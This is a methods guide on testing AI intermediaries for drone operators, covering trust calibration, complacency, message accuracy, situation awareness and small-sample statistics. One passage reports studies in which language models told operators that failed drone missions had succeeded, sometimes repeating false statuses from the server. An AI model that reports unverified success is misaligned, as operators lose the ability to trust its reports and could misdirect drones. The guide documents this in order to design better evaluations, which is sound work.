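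The method cannot be used directly for Operator A, because a rate of 100% has no finite position on the bell curve. A standard fix is to add half an acceptance to each count and one route to each total. This gives Operator A a sensitivity of about 0.6, even though A accepted right and wrong routes alike. Small studies often produce rates of 0% or 100%, so researchers should publish the raw counts, with the sensitivity figure as a supplement.

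An operator can also accept a proposal without relying on the AI, for example if they had already decided to send Blue to the north field before the AI proposed it. Researchers can separate agreement from reliance by asking operators to choose before they see the AI's proposal and again afterwards. This doubles the planning work in a drone mission, so it fits better in a separate exercise with 20 or 30 still maps.

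Researchers can also compare results instead of acceptance rates, by checking whether the operator does better with the AI than alone. If Operator B gets 94% of routes right when plotting by hand, the AI has not improved B's accuracy, even though B uses it skilfully. It may still have saved time.

### How many errors it takes

Operator B caught eight of the ten wrong routes. An operator who catches only half of all errors in the long run would do at least that well about one time in 18. The 95% confidence interval for Operator B's true catch rate is 49% to 94%. For an operator who caught five of ten, it is 24% to 76%. The two intervals overlap so much that we can't say with any confidence which operator is better at catching errors.

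The estimate for right routes is tighter because there were more of them. Operator B approved 38 of 40, which is compatible with a true rate from 83% to 99%. Catching 80 of 100 errors would narrow the interval for wrong routes to between 71% and 87%, but few operators will review that many. An AI that is wrong once in 20 proposals would make about ten errors in 200 proposals, which would take almost seven hours to review at two minutes each.

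Most small drone studies therefore can't measure how well any one operator catches errors, but they can show a dramatic failure. If seven operators each face two obvious errors and together catch only one of the 14, something is wrong with the supervision, whatever the exact rate.

### Trust that changes during the mission

An AI's accuracy can change during a mission, and an operator's trust should follow it. Researchers can test this by splitting the mission into blocks and comparing how many proposals the operator expects the AI to get right in each block with how many it does. In a mission with three blocks of 20 proposals, the AI might get 18 right, then 12, then 18. An operator who forecasts 18 for every block hasn't noticed the drop. Forecasts of 18, 16 and 13 suggest that the operator noticed the drop late and then missed the recovery.

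In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task that involved recognising a picture they had seen before. In each trial, they made a choice, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and then rated their trust by marking a line. Besides the aid's accuracy, outcome bias and a contrast effect affected how their trust changed. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In a contrast effect, people compare the aid with something else, such as their own performance.

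A drone operator may forgive a bad route because the drone found the missing person anyway, or lose trust over a reasonable route because the drone found nobody. A fall in trust after a failed mission is therefore poor evidence that the operator noticed a mistake by the AI. Asking the operator what went wrong helps.

### Where the drone evidence began

Two decades ago, researchers were already testing how drone operators respond to an aid that makes mistakes. The aid was an alarm, which is much simpler than a language model. It could sound when nothing was wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something was wrong (a miss).

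In this research, "reliance" has a narrower meaning than usual, which is assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent. "Compliance" means responding when the alarm sounds. An operator who never checks the batteries because they expect the AI to report any problem shows reliance, and one who acts at once on a low-battery warning shows compliance.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, divided 39 student pilots into four groups. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, looked for camouflaged objects on the way and watched gauges for system failures, which occurred ten times. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were 60% reliable. One alarm produced three false alarms and one miss, and the other three misses and one false alarm. The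 researchers told pilots which kind of mistake to expect but not how often.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Delay before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
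| Camouflaged objects spotted when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

When the pilots were not busy, all four groups detected every failure. When they were busy, the pilots with unreliable alarms did worse than those with no alarm at all. False alarms made pilots slow to look, and they then spent about seven more seconds making sure the alarm was real. Pilots whose alarms missed failures looked promptly when the alarm sounded, but they also kept watching the gauges while it was silent, and they seemed to spot fewer camouflaged objects as a result.

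The groups had only about ten pilots each, and the result for camouflaged objects was marginally significant. But the drop from 100% to 42% is large enough to take seriously.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, reported two similar experiments with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. When the aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that the two effects were relatively independent, but the eye-tracking results suggest some overlap, because pilots who had mostly false alarms watched the gauges about as much as pilots with no alarm.

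A single trust score might have been equally low for both unreliable alarms, even though they needed different fixes. Researchers testing an AI intermediary should count false warnings and missed problems separately, and record how quickly operators act on a warning and how often they check when there is no warning.

Wickens and colleagues also cite a threshold of about 70% reliability, below which such automation stops being useful. Wickens and Dixon argued for it in a 2007 review of earlier experiments. The threshold is a helpful warning, but it comes from aids that detect problems for busy people. An intermediary that gets 75% of orders right isn't necessarily good enough, because a wrong order moves a drone, while a false alarm only wastes time.

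### Advice from language models

Recent experiments have moved from alarms to advice in ordinary language, mostly in tasks far from drone control.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment (the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance), participants could accept or override an AI's advice. Some versions of the interface gave more detailed advice or explanations in ordinary language. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in only 9.7%, so they would have been right in at least 11 more trials out of every 100 if they had accepted everything. The versions differed in how often people followed correct advice, but richer interfaces did not detectably help them reject wrong advice.

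In signal detection terms, the interfaces seem to have changed how readily people accepted advice more than how well they judged it. Researchers who measured only how often people accepted advice with an improved drone interface could easily mistake a change in willingness to accept it for a change in judgment.

People can learn how far to rely on a language model if they find out when it is wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from a language model over several rounds and then saw the correct answers. They adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few rounds. The researchers point out that such feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. Drone operators can see on the map when a drone flies to the wrong field, but they get much less feedback when the AI reports that a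 house is empty and nobody goes inside to check.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer a question, but access to AI advice nearly eliminated that choice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. Rewarding accuracy helped only partly, as people then asked for advice less, declined somewhat more often and answered more accurately.

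A drone study can borrow this idea by adding a third button, alongside "approve" and "reject", that sends the order back for clarification. An operator who never uses it, even when the AI's message is ambiguous, is relying on the AI in a way that a count of approvals would not show.

These experiments do not settle whether people usually rely on AI too much or too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance to be more common, though this depended heavily on context. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasises automation bias, the tendency to depend too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the report, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A student answering quiz questions and a firefighter who must explain a crashed drone may well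 err in opposite directions, so a drone study has to allow for both kinds of error.

There is less evidence from drone operators themselves. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), which studies software that looks for cyberattacks on drones, reports that it is still unclear whether talking to the AI helps people think or leads them to rely on it inappropriately. The question applies to most proposed intermediaries, since they use a chat window or voice.

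### Complacency

A complacent operator checks the AI less than its record justifies. Questionnaires are bad at revealing this, because an operator who stops checking has less to do and no longer sees the AI's mistakes. That operator would therefore report low workload and high trust, which are the results developers hope to find.

Not checking is sometimes sensible. Suppose checking a route on the map takes 20 seconds and fixing a wrong one takes ten minutes. If the AI gets one route in 20 wrong, an operator who doesn't check loses an average of 30 seconds per route, so checking is worth the time. If it gets one in 50 wrong, the average loss is 12 seconds, and skipping the check is reasonable. This assumes that a check always finds the mistake and that a mistake only wastes time. Where a wrong route could hurt someone, the operator should check at either rate.

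Before calling an operator complacent, researchers need to know how often the AI makes errors, how serious an error would be, and what the operator checked. A log should show which routes the operator opened on the map before approving them. Someone can open a map without studying it, so the log is an imperfect measure, but an operator who approved 40 routes and opened two of them has clearly stopped supervising most of the plan.

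Complacency may also grow over a long shift. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, studied 131 participants in a multi-drone simulation to see how time on task and automation reliability affect accuracy and dependence on automation. A study of seven operators in a 20-minute mission can't answer that question.

Researchers also cannot identify the operators at risk beforehand with a questionnaire. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire meant to measure people's tendency toward complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, though they say the idea needs more research.

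## Measuring whether the AI's messages are clear and correct

An operator who has stopped checking the map depends entirely on the AI's messages, so those messages must be clear and accurate. Researchers often test this by asking operators how clear the messages were. Operators can judge whether a message was easy to read, but they may not notice that they misunderstood it, and they usually can't tell from the text whether it was true.

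### Four questions about one message

In the earlier example, the operator found "Blue is handling 25 to 28" easy to read but wrongly took it to mean that Blue had finished searching. The AI had understood the order, since it gave the points to Blue. The message was true when it appeared but did not mention that Blue's battery would run low. A single clarity rating combines how easy the message was to read, whether the operator understood it, whether the AI understood the order, and whether the message was true and complete.

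| Question | How to measure it | Can a rating answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the message read well? | Operators' ratings | Yes |
| Did the operator understand it? | Comprehension questions, read-back | Only roughly, because people can misunderstand without knowing it |
| Did the AI understand the operator? | Counts of misread orders and repeated commands | Only for mistakes the operator noticed |
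| Was the message true? | Comparison with flight data | No |

### Did the message read well?

A rating scale works here if each item covers only one thing. "The AI's messages were clear and accurate" covers two, and the operator may not know whether the messages were accurate. A better item is "I could read the AI's messages quickly", rated from 1 to 7 separately for status reports, error messages and requests for clarification. If status reports average 6.2 and error messages 3.1, the developers know to rewrite the error messages.

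Text that reads well can also make people too confident in its content. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In one set of experiments, participants saw some answers with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words) and some with only a nine-word statement of how sure the model was. Participants gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer.

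But longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word statements, compared with 50% for guessing. The study was published recently in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025) but used models that are now old. Newer work has found a similar pattern. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question. With the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Practice may account for part of the increase, because the explanations came in the second phase.

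Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, about 200 people in all, who made decisions with an AI's advice. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without explanations, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. Confidence was already high without explanations, so it had less room to rise.

Researchers running a drone study should assume that message length can affect the ratings. If a new version of the AI writes longer messages and gets higher ratings for clarity and trust, they should test long and short messages containing the same facts before concluding that the new version communicates better.

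### Did the operator understand it?

Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers. After the message about Blue, the researchers could ask "Which of points 25 to 28 has Blue already searched?" and offer "all", "some", "none" and "the message doesn't tell me". The last answer is correct, and "all" is the likely misreading. "Which points did the message mention?" would be a poor question because the operator could copy the answer without understanding the message.

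Researchers should report the result for each message, because a good overall score can hide a message that most operators misunderstand. Suppose seven operators each answer one question about each of six messages, and the numbers of correct answers are 7, 7, 6, 7, 2 and 7. The overall score is 36 out of 42, or 86%, but five of the seven operators misunderstood the fifth message. That is a serious problem if the message was about a drone running out of battery.

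Operators also learn from the questions what to look for. Someone who has just answered a question about which points Blue has searched will probably check the map after the next handover. Researchers can avoid this by replaying the messages after the mission, though by then operators will know how some events turned out.

Another option is read-back, in which pilots repeat an air traffic controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch mistakes. In a drone study, the operator tells the facilitator what the AI's message means and predicts what the drone will do next. Operators must use their own words, because they could repeat "Blue is handling 25 to 28" perfectly without understanding it. The facilitator scores the answer against a written key that covers the drone, the action, the place, and whether the action is finished or only planned. Speaking takes time and attention,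 so researchers should use read-back for a few important messages, at the same points in every mission.

The AI can also read back orders before acting, for example by displaying "Yellow returns now. Blue adds 25 to 28 to the end of its route. Confirm?" The operator can then catch a wrong drone or number, but some operators will confirm without reading. Researchers can measure how many do this by putting a deliberate error in the read-back, such as Red in place of Blue.

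### Did the AI understand the operator?

To count misread orders, researchers need to know what the operator meant. They can give each operator cards that each describe a goal, such as "Yellow should land now, and another drone should cover its remaining points", and let the operator choose the words. Afterwards they compare the commands in the software's log with the goal on the card. Operators will also give orders of their own, and for those the researchers can replay the mission with them and ask what they meant.

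Suppose seven operators give 56 orders. The AI carries out 48 correctly the first time and another five after asking for clarification. It misreads two and refuses one. The operators notice only one of the misreadings, so their ratings of how well the AI understood them would reflect at most one of those mistakes.

Repeated commands are easy to count, but they can have several causes. Ludwig and colleagues' live flights of their system, COLA, show why researchers should read the surrounding conversation. In the second flight, safety pilots launched the drones and the operator told the AI to take control. The AI declined, reporting that safety conditions were not met, and the operator kept repeating the command. After the flight, the team found signs of a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the AI refused again on the third flight. The fourth flight worked after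 the team refined the safety instructions in the AI's prompt.

The AI had evidently understood the order and refused it, but in a log those repeated commands would look like orders it had failed to understand. The operator did not know how to respond to the refusal, and if the altitude reading was wrong, the stated reason may have been wrong too. Ludwig and colleagues concluded that the system needed clearer confirmation and a fallback way to take control. A more useful refusal would give the reading and the next step, for example "Yellow is at 38 m and must be above 50 m. Climb and try again, or leave the safety pilot in control."

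Two refusals are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they justify rewriting the message. The interface's chat history stores the exact prompt and output behind each exchange, so researchers can easily look for more cases after the mission and count commands, clarification requests and refusals.

### Was the message true?

Ramos Silva and Burke had language models fly set missions, nearly all in simulation. A separate program read each drone's position, altitude and other data during the flight, and the server logged every command. The researchers scored each trial from these records, not from the model's own account, checking for example whether the drone had reached the required altitude or position. They stored the model's closing report separately so that they could compare it with the records.

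Of 1,037 scored trials, 123 failed. In 62 of the failed trials, the model reported a success to the operator. In 30 of those 62, the model was repeating a false statement from the researchers' own server.

In the largest group of failures, which covered 20 trials, a model told the drone to fly somewhere and received the status "success". The status meant that the autopilot had accepted the command, but the model took it to mean that the drone had arrived and immediately sent the next command. It reported all 20 missions as successes, although the tool's description explained what the status meant. In another 16 trials, the server accepted a mission and reported that it had started, but the drone never flew some of the mission's legs. In ten of these trials, the model passed on the server's report that the mission was complete.

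One closing message announced "MISSION COMPLETE" but also gave the drone's true position, 1,209 metres from the launch point. An operator who read the whole message could have noticed the contradiction, but most false reports would have been harder to spot from the text. There were no false claims in the 18 failed trials of the kinds where the error was plainly visible to the model.

A clear report can therefore be false, and the operator reading it cannot tell whether the mistake came from the model or the software behind it. The difference matters to developers because a better model might notice that a report contradicts the drone's position, but the software also has to stop sending false reports. These trials had no human supervisor, so they do not show how many operators would have believed the messages. False successes made up only about 6% of all trials, which could make them harder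 to catch because an operator who believed every report of success would usually be right.

In a small study, researchers can list every factual claim in the AI's messages, such as "Yellow has landed", and compare each with the flight data for the moment it appeared on the screen. If three of 60 claims are false, the report should describe all three and their consequences, because a false claim about a landing matters more than one about the time.

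They also have to decide in advance what counts as true. Ramos Silva and Burke at first counted a drone as having arrived if it was within 15 metres, but the software's instructions to the models allowed 20 metres, so a model could follow them correctly and still fail. They changed the scoring to 20 metres, which turned three failures into passes.

A check that leaves out part of the order can also pass a false claim. In the simplest mission, the order was to take off, hover for about ten seconds and land. All 110 simulated trials passed, but the scoring checked the drone's altitude and whether its motors were armed, not how long it hovered. The hovers lasted from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, and only 26 were within two seconds of the requested time. In nine cases, a model announced a ten-second wait in the same message as the command that ended the wait.

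Flight data can also be wrong. One software library's documentation describes battery level as a fraction from 0 to 1, but with one version of the autopilot it returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%, so a warning set to appear below 0.25 would never have appeared. Until the researchers corrected the reading, a message such as "no battery warnings" would have been accurate but dangerously misleading.

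### Does the operator know what is happening?

An operator can understand every message and still lose track of the mission, especially with many drones. Researchers commonly measure situation awareness in two ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation, hide the displays and ask the operator questions with right answers. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate their own awareness after the mission.

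The usual SART score adds the operator's ratings of their understanding and their available attention, then subtracts their rating of the demand on their attention. Suppose an operator rates understanding 5, available attention 5 and demand 4, each out of 7, for a score of 6. If demand rises to 6 in a busier mission and the other ratings stay the same, the score falls to 4, although the operator reports understanding just as much. The score therefore partly measures workload.

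*FleetScape* used both methods with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. Each supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings, in seven-minute missions, and the researchers varied the order. The simulation froze three times per mission, once during normal flight and twice during problems with the drones' satellite positioning. At each freeze, pilots answered three questions about the mission and three about the drones. The questions about the drones were how many had stopped working automatically, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute.

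| Average for six pilots | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT, mission progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| SAGAT, drone status (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| SART | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Workload on the Bedford scale (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of the drones fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones and hardly changed after that, but the pilots' own SART ratings kept falling. From those ratings alone, the researchers would have concluded that awareness dropped about as much between 10 and 15 drones as between 5 and 10. The pilots may have rated their awareness lower because they knew they were busier.

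Pilots' scores for identifying which buildings had active drones rose from 0.65 to 0.80 as the fleet grew. The researchers credit the display, but there were only five buildings, so with 15 drones in the air, "all of them" would often have been a good guess.

The fall in points covered per drone has a similar problem. The mission had 532 inspection points, so if each counted once, 15 drones could have averaged at most about 35. Some of the decline was therefore unavoidable, however well the pilots supervised.

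*FleetScape* tested only one display, so it can't show that the display improved awareness. Its results do suggest that awareness of individual drones suffers somewhere between 5 and 10 drones. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern when people operated unmanned vehicles in an inspection task, with situation awareness falling by about 20% as workload rose.

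SAGAT has more evidence behind it than SART. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. SAGAT detected the difference that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with a large enough sample and a separate analysis for each question or level of awareness. Self-ratings usually did not match SAGAT scores. They seemed to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who had done well tended to rate their awareness higher afterwards.

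These percentages may be too favourable, since studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) makes a related criticism of a synthesis by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT. The synthesis used statistical significance to select published results on how awareness relates to performance, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is. SAGAT is still the better choice in a simulator, because an operator who has missed something important can't report that on a rating scale.

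Freezing a simulation to question the operator has drawbacks. Reviews disagree about whether the freezes disturb the operator, though none of the 11 studies in one review found that they harmed performance. Researchers also have to write new questions for each mission. They can't freeze a real flight, so they may have to ask questions while the operator works. According to Moens and colleagues, the best-known method for doing this detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies, and operators could postpone a question until they were less busy.

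A study of an AI intermediary can fit three freezes per mission, with four to six questions at each. At least one question should depend on something the AI reported shortly before the freeze. If operators know where the drones are but get that question wrong, the problem is with the AI's messages rather than the map.

### How much the AI should tell the operator

A message can leave out what the operator needs, as the one about Blue did. Adding the missing facts makes it longer, and the operator has to read it while watching the map. At four words a second, a 60-word message takes 15 seconds to read. If three drones each produce one every minute, the operator spends 45 seconds of every minute reading. With 12-word messages, that falls to nine seconds.

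Agent transparency is how much an automated system shows about what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent systems. About half were military, mostly involving drones or support for ground troops.

Extra information either improved situation awareness or had no effect in the nine experiments that measured it. The result seemed to depend on what the information contained. Operators in a nuclear control room rated their awareness higher when the system reported both which equipment had failed and why, but not when it reported only which equipment had failed. In another experiment, a robot explained that it was turning because of an obstacle. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision did not improve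 awareness, presumably because people could work that out for themselves.

Only two experiments found higher workload with more transparency. In one, people looked at the display for longer. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose, mainly because of physical demand, and the researchers suspected that participants were counting the extra reading as physical effort. In the rest, workload stayed the same or fell.

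Transparency mostly had good effects on performance. In several experiments, it helped people accept more of the system's correct proposals and reject more of its wrong ones. Other experiments found no difference, and none found worse decisions. The effects on response time were mixed. In one nuclear plant experiment, the extra information appeared on separate displays, and operators noticed fewer problems in the plant.

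This is encouraging, but it does not show that operators can read more text without extra workload. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the job. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, so the smallest studies could have missed an increase in workload. The review covers work up to January 2021, before today's chat interfaces, and many of its systems showed information through icons, colours and map symbols that people can take in at a glance. A chat window competes with the map for attention, much like the separate displays in the nuclear experiment.

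The extra words should therefore tell the operator something they can't easily see. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on drone swarms that describes the same trade-off between giving operators enough detail to stay aware and giving them more than they can handle. Their interface shows a short message and lets the operator open the prompt and output behind it. This is sensible when the operator has time to look, but few will read a prompt while a drone is off course.

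*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) suggests that an AI should give more detail when people can't check its answer themselves. People who already knew how to solve a problem judged the AI's answer most accurately when they saw the answer alone. Those who could not solve it did better with an explanation, and a list of points for and against the answer made them less likely to believe a wrong one. A short message is enough for a planned route, because the operator can check it on the map. When the operator can't check a claim, such as whether a house is empty, the AI should give the evidence on both sides, such as "No people seen in 12 images. Two rooms not visible."

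Brief statements of certainty can also help. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, "I am not sure" lowered people's estimates of the model's accuracy and "I am sure" raised them. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to its real accuracy and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benefit depends on this match, so an AI that expresses the same certainty in every message doesn't help the operator judge which ones to trust.

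Researchers can test the trade-off between short and detailed messages by giving each operator both versions of the same messages and measuring comprehension, workload and seeded errors caught. Suppose the detailed version raises comprehension from 36 to 40 correct answers out of 42, but only three of seven operators catch a wrong route on the map, while five catch it with the short version. A difference of two operators could easily be chance. Still, if the logs show that the operators who missed the route were reading at the time, the developers have good reason to shorten the messages.

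## Analysing results from a handful of participants

After the missions, researchers have a few numbers for each operator and must judge how much of any pattern in them could be due to chance. With seven operators, they can do most of the arithmetic by hand.

### Seven operators, one line each

Suppose seven operators each fly one mission by plotting waypoints and one through the AI intermediary. These are their raw NASA-TLX scores from 0 to 100, rounded to whole numbers.

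| Operator | Plotting waypoints | With the AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 48 | 24 |
| 2 | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| 3 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 5 | 55 | 47 | 8 |
| 6 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| 7 | 47 | 51 | −4 |
| Average | 53 | 43 | 10 |

Before calculating anything else, the researchers should plot each operator's scores. They can put the waypoint scores on the left of a chart and the AI scores on the right, and join each operator's two scores with a line. Here five lines slope down, one is flat and one slopes up. A bar chart of the two averages would hide this, because it would look the same if one operator's score had fallen by 70 and nobody else's had changed.

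The lines also show that the three operators with the highest waypoint scores had the biggest drops. The AI may help most when people are struggling, but the drops could also be regression to the mean. Someone who happens to give an unusually high rating on one mission will probably give a more typical one on the next, whatever the AI does. One mission per condition isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Colouring the lines by which condition came first may also reveal an order effect.

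### From seven differences to an interval

The operators use the scale differently, so the analysis should start from each person's drop, or paired difference. The seven drops average 10 points, and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around that average, is also 10.

The standard error, which measures how far the average would typically vary from one group of seven to another, is 10/√7, or 3.8. To get a 95% confidence interval, the researchers multiply it by 2.45, the value for seven people in a standard table (the t distribution with six degrees of freedom). This is larger than the 1.96 used for a very large sample because seven people give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval is 10 ± 9.2, or about 1 to 19.

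The data are reasonably compatible with a true average drop of one point, which would make no practical difference to an operator, and with a drop of 19, which would be a big improvement. The researchers can say the AI probably lowered the ratings, but they can't say it lowered them by 10 points.

If the researchers ignored the pairing and treated the 14 scores as coming from 14 different people, the interval would widen to about −3 to 23. With 28 operators and the same average and standard deviation, the paired interval would narrow to 6 to 14.

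A single participant can also change the result. Without Operator 1, the average drop is 7.7 and the interval runs from about −1 to 17. The researchers have no reason to exclude Operator 1, but readers should know how much the result depends on that one person.

The calculation assumes that the differences come from a roughly bell-shaped population. Thompson Rivers University's textbook lesson *Inference for One Mean or a Mean Difference from Two Paired Groups* explains that this assumption matters most in samples of fewer than about 30, and recommends checking it with a graph. With seven points, a graph can reveal only an obvious problem, such as one very large drop. The interval also accounts only for chance variation, not for operators who wanted to please the developers or a baseline that nobody would use in practice.

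An interval that includes zero is not evidence that the AI made no difference. If the average drop had been 3 points with the same spread, the interval would have run from −6 to 12, which is consistent with a large benefit or some harm.

### Tests that count or rank

Many researchers also report a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the AI made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The usual test for paired differences, the paired t-test, makes the same bell-shape assumption as the interval and gives a p-value of 0.038 here.

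An exact test lists every possible outcome and counts how many are at least as extreme as the real one. The simplest is the sign test, which looks only at whether each score went up or down. If the AI makes no difference, each score is equally likely to do either. Seven operators can produce 2⁷ = 128 patterns of ups and downs, and all seven scores move the same way in only two of them. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/128, or about 0.016. With five operators it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a two-sided sign test with five people cannot reach 0.05.

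| Operators whose score changed | p-value if all changed the same way | p-value if one went the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.004 | 0.039 |

The sign test leaves out ties, so it excludes Operator 6, whose score did not change. The remaining five drops and one rise give a p-value of 0.22. If one operator's score changes in the opposite direction from the rest, a study needs at least nine operators with changed scores to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

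The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the changes by size. The six changes, from smallest to largest, are 4, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 24, and only the smallest is a rise. Of the 64 possible patterns of rises and falls, four are at least this lopsided, which gives a p-value of 4/64, or 0.0625. With five people, this test can't reach 0.05 either.

Ranking limits the effect of extreme scores. Suppose Operator 1's score had fallen by 54 points instead of 24. The average drop would rise to 14, but the standard deviation would nearly double, the interval would widen to between −4 and 32, and the t-test would no longer be significant. The Wilcoxon p-value would stay at 0.0625 because that drop was already the largest. Ranking also makes sense if equal steps on the scale don't mean equal steps in workload.

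Some textbooks advise against t-tests for very small samples. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, checked this advice by simulating each situation 100,000 times with two, three or five people in a group. When the data were normally distributed and there was no real difference, the test gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as it should. With five people, the one-sample test, which is equivalent to a paired test, detected a true difference of one standard deviation 40% of the time and a difference of two standard deviations 91% of the time.

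The t-test did worse with strongly skewed data. The one-sample version had a false-alarm rate of 15% with three people and still 14% with 15 people. If the AI has no effect, paired differences are usually less skewed than that, because rises and drops of the same size are about equally likely. Even so, a t-test on a handful of skewed differences is unreliable.

In the invented study, the three tests gave p-values of 0.038, 0.0625 and 0.22, so researchers should choose both the test and the scoring method before the first session. For seven sets of workload ratings, the Wilcoxon test is a good choice, reported with the interval. Researchers should also avoid reading too much into the significance threshold, because a drop in ratings for all five operators in a study is still evidence that the AI lowers ratings, even though the p-value can't go below 0.0625.

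The sign test also works for yes-or-no results, such as the earlier example in which five of seven operators caught a wrong route with short messages and three with detailed ones. If the three who caught it with detailed messages also caught it with short ones, only two operators' results differed between the conditions. The p-value is then 2/4, or 0.5, which is the lowest the test can give with two such operators.

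### What seven people can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They express effect size as a standardised difference, which is the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The table shows how many operators a paired t-test needs.

| True standardised difference | Drop in points if the standard deviation is 10 | Operators needed for 80% power |
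|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 13 | 7 |

Seven operators are enough only if the true standardised difference is at least about 1.3, which is very large. If it is 0.5, the study has about a 20% chance of a significant result. Comparing separate groups takes far more people. *Bloom* (2025), a study of language models that help people change their behaviour, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.3 would take at least 90 people if each person served as their own comparison, and at least 352 in a comparison of two groups.

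Few studies in neighbouring fields report a power analysis. *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022) looked at 68 papers from two human–robot interaction conferences that reported experiments with people, and found that only five mentioned one. Some newer studies do. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), which tests a robot guide dog, calculated that it needed 12 participants, then added 25% to allow for rank-based tests, giving 15. But the calculation assumed a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference.

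Researchers who can't find more operators can reduce the noise instead. Dix points out in *Gaining power (1)* that a narrow group of users or a carefully chosen task makes a difference easier to see, but makes the results less general. Seven search-and-rescue pilots from one unit will probably vary less than seven people with mixed backgrounds, but the results will apply mainly to pilots like them.

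### Why a significant result is probably too big

With seven operators, a paired t-test is significant only if the observed standardised difference is at least 2.45/√7, or 0.92. If the true value is 0.5, every significant result is at least 1.8 times too large. For example, if the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10, a true drop of 5 points would be significant only if the study measured a drop of more than 9. Studies that measured a drop close to 5 points would report "no significant difference", and some would never be published.

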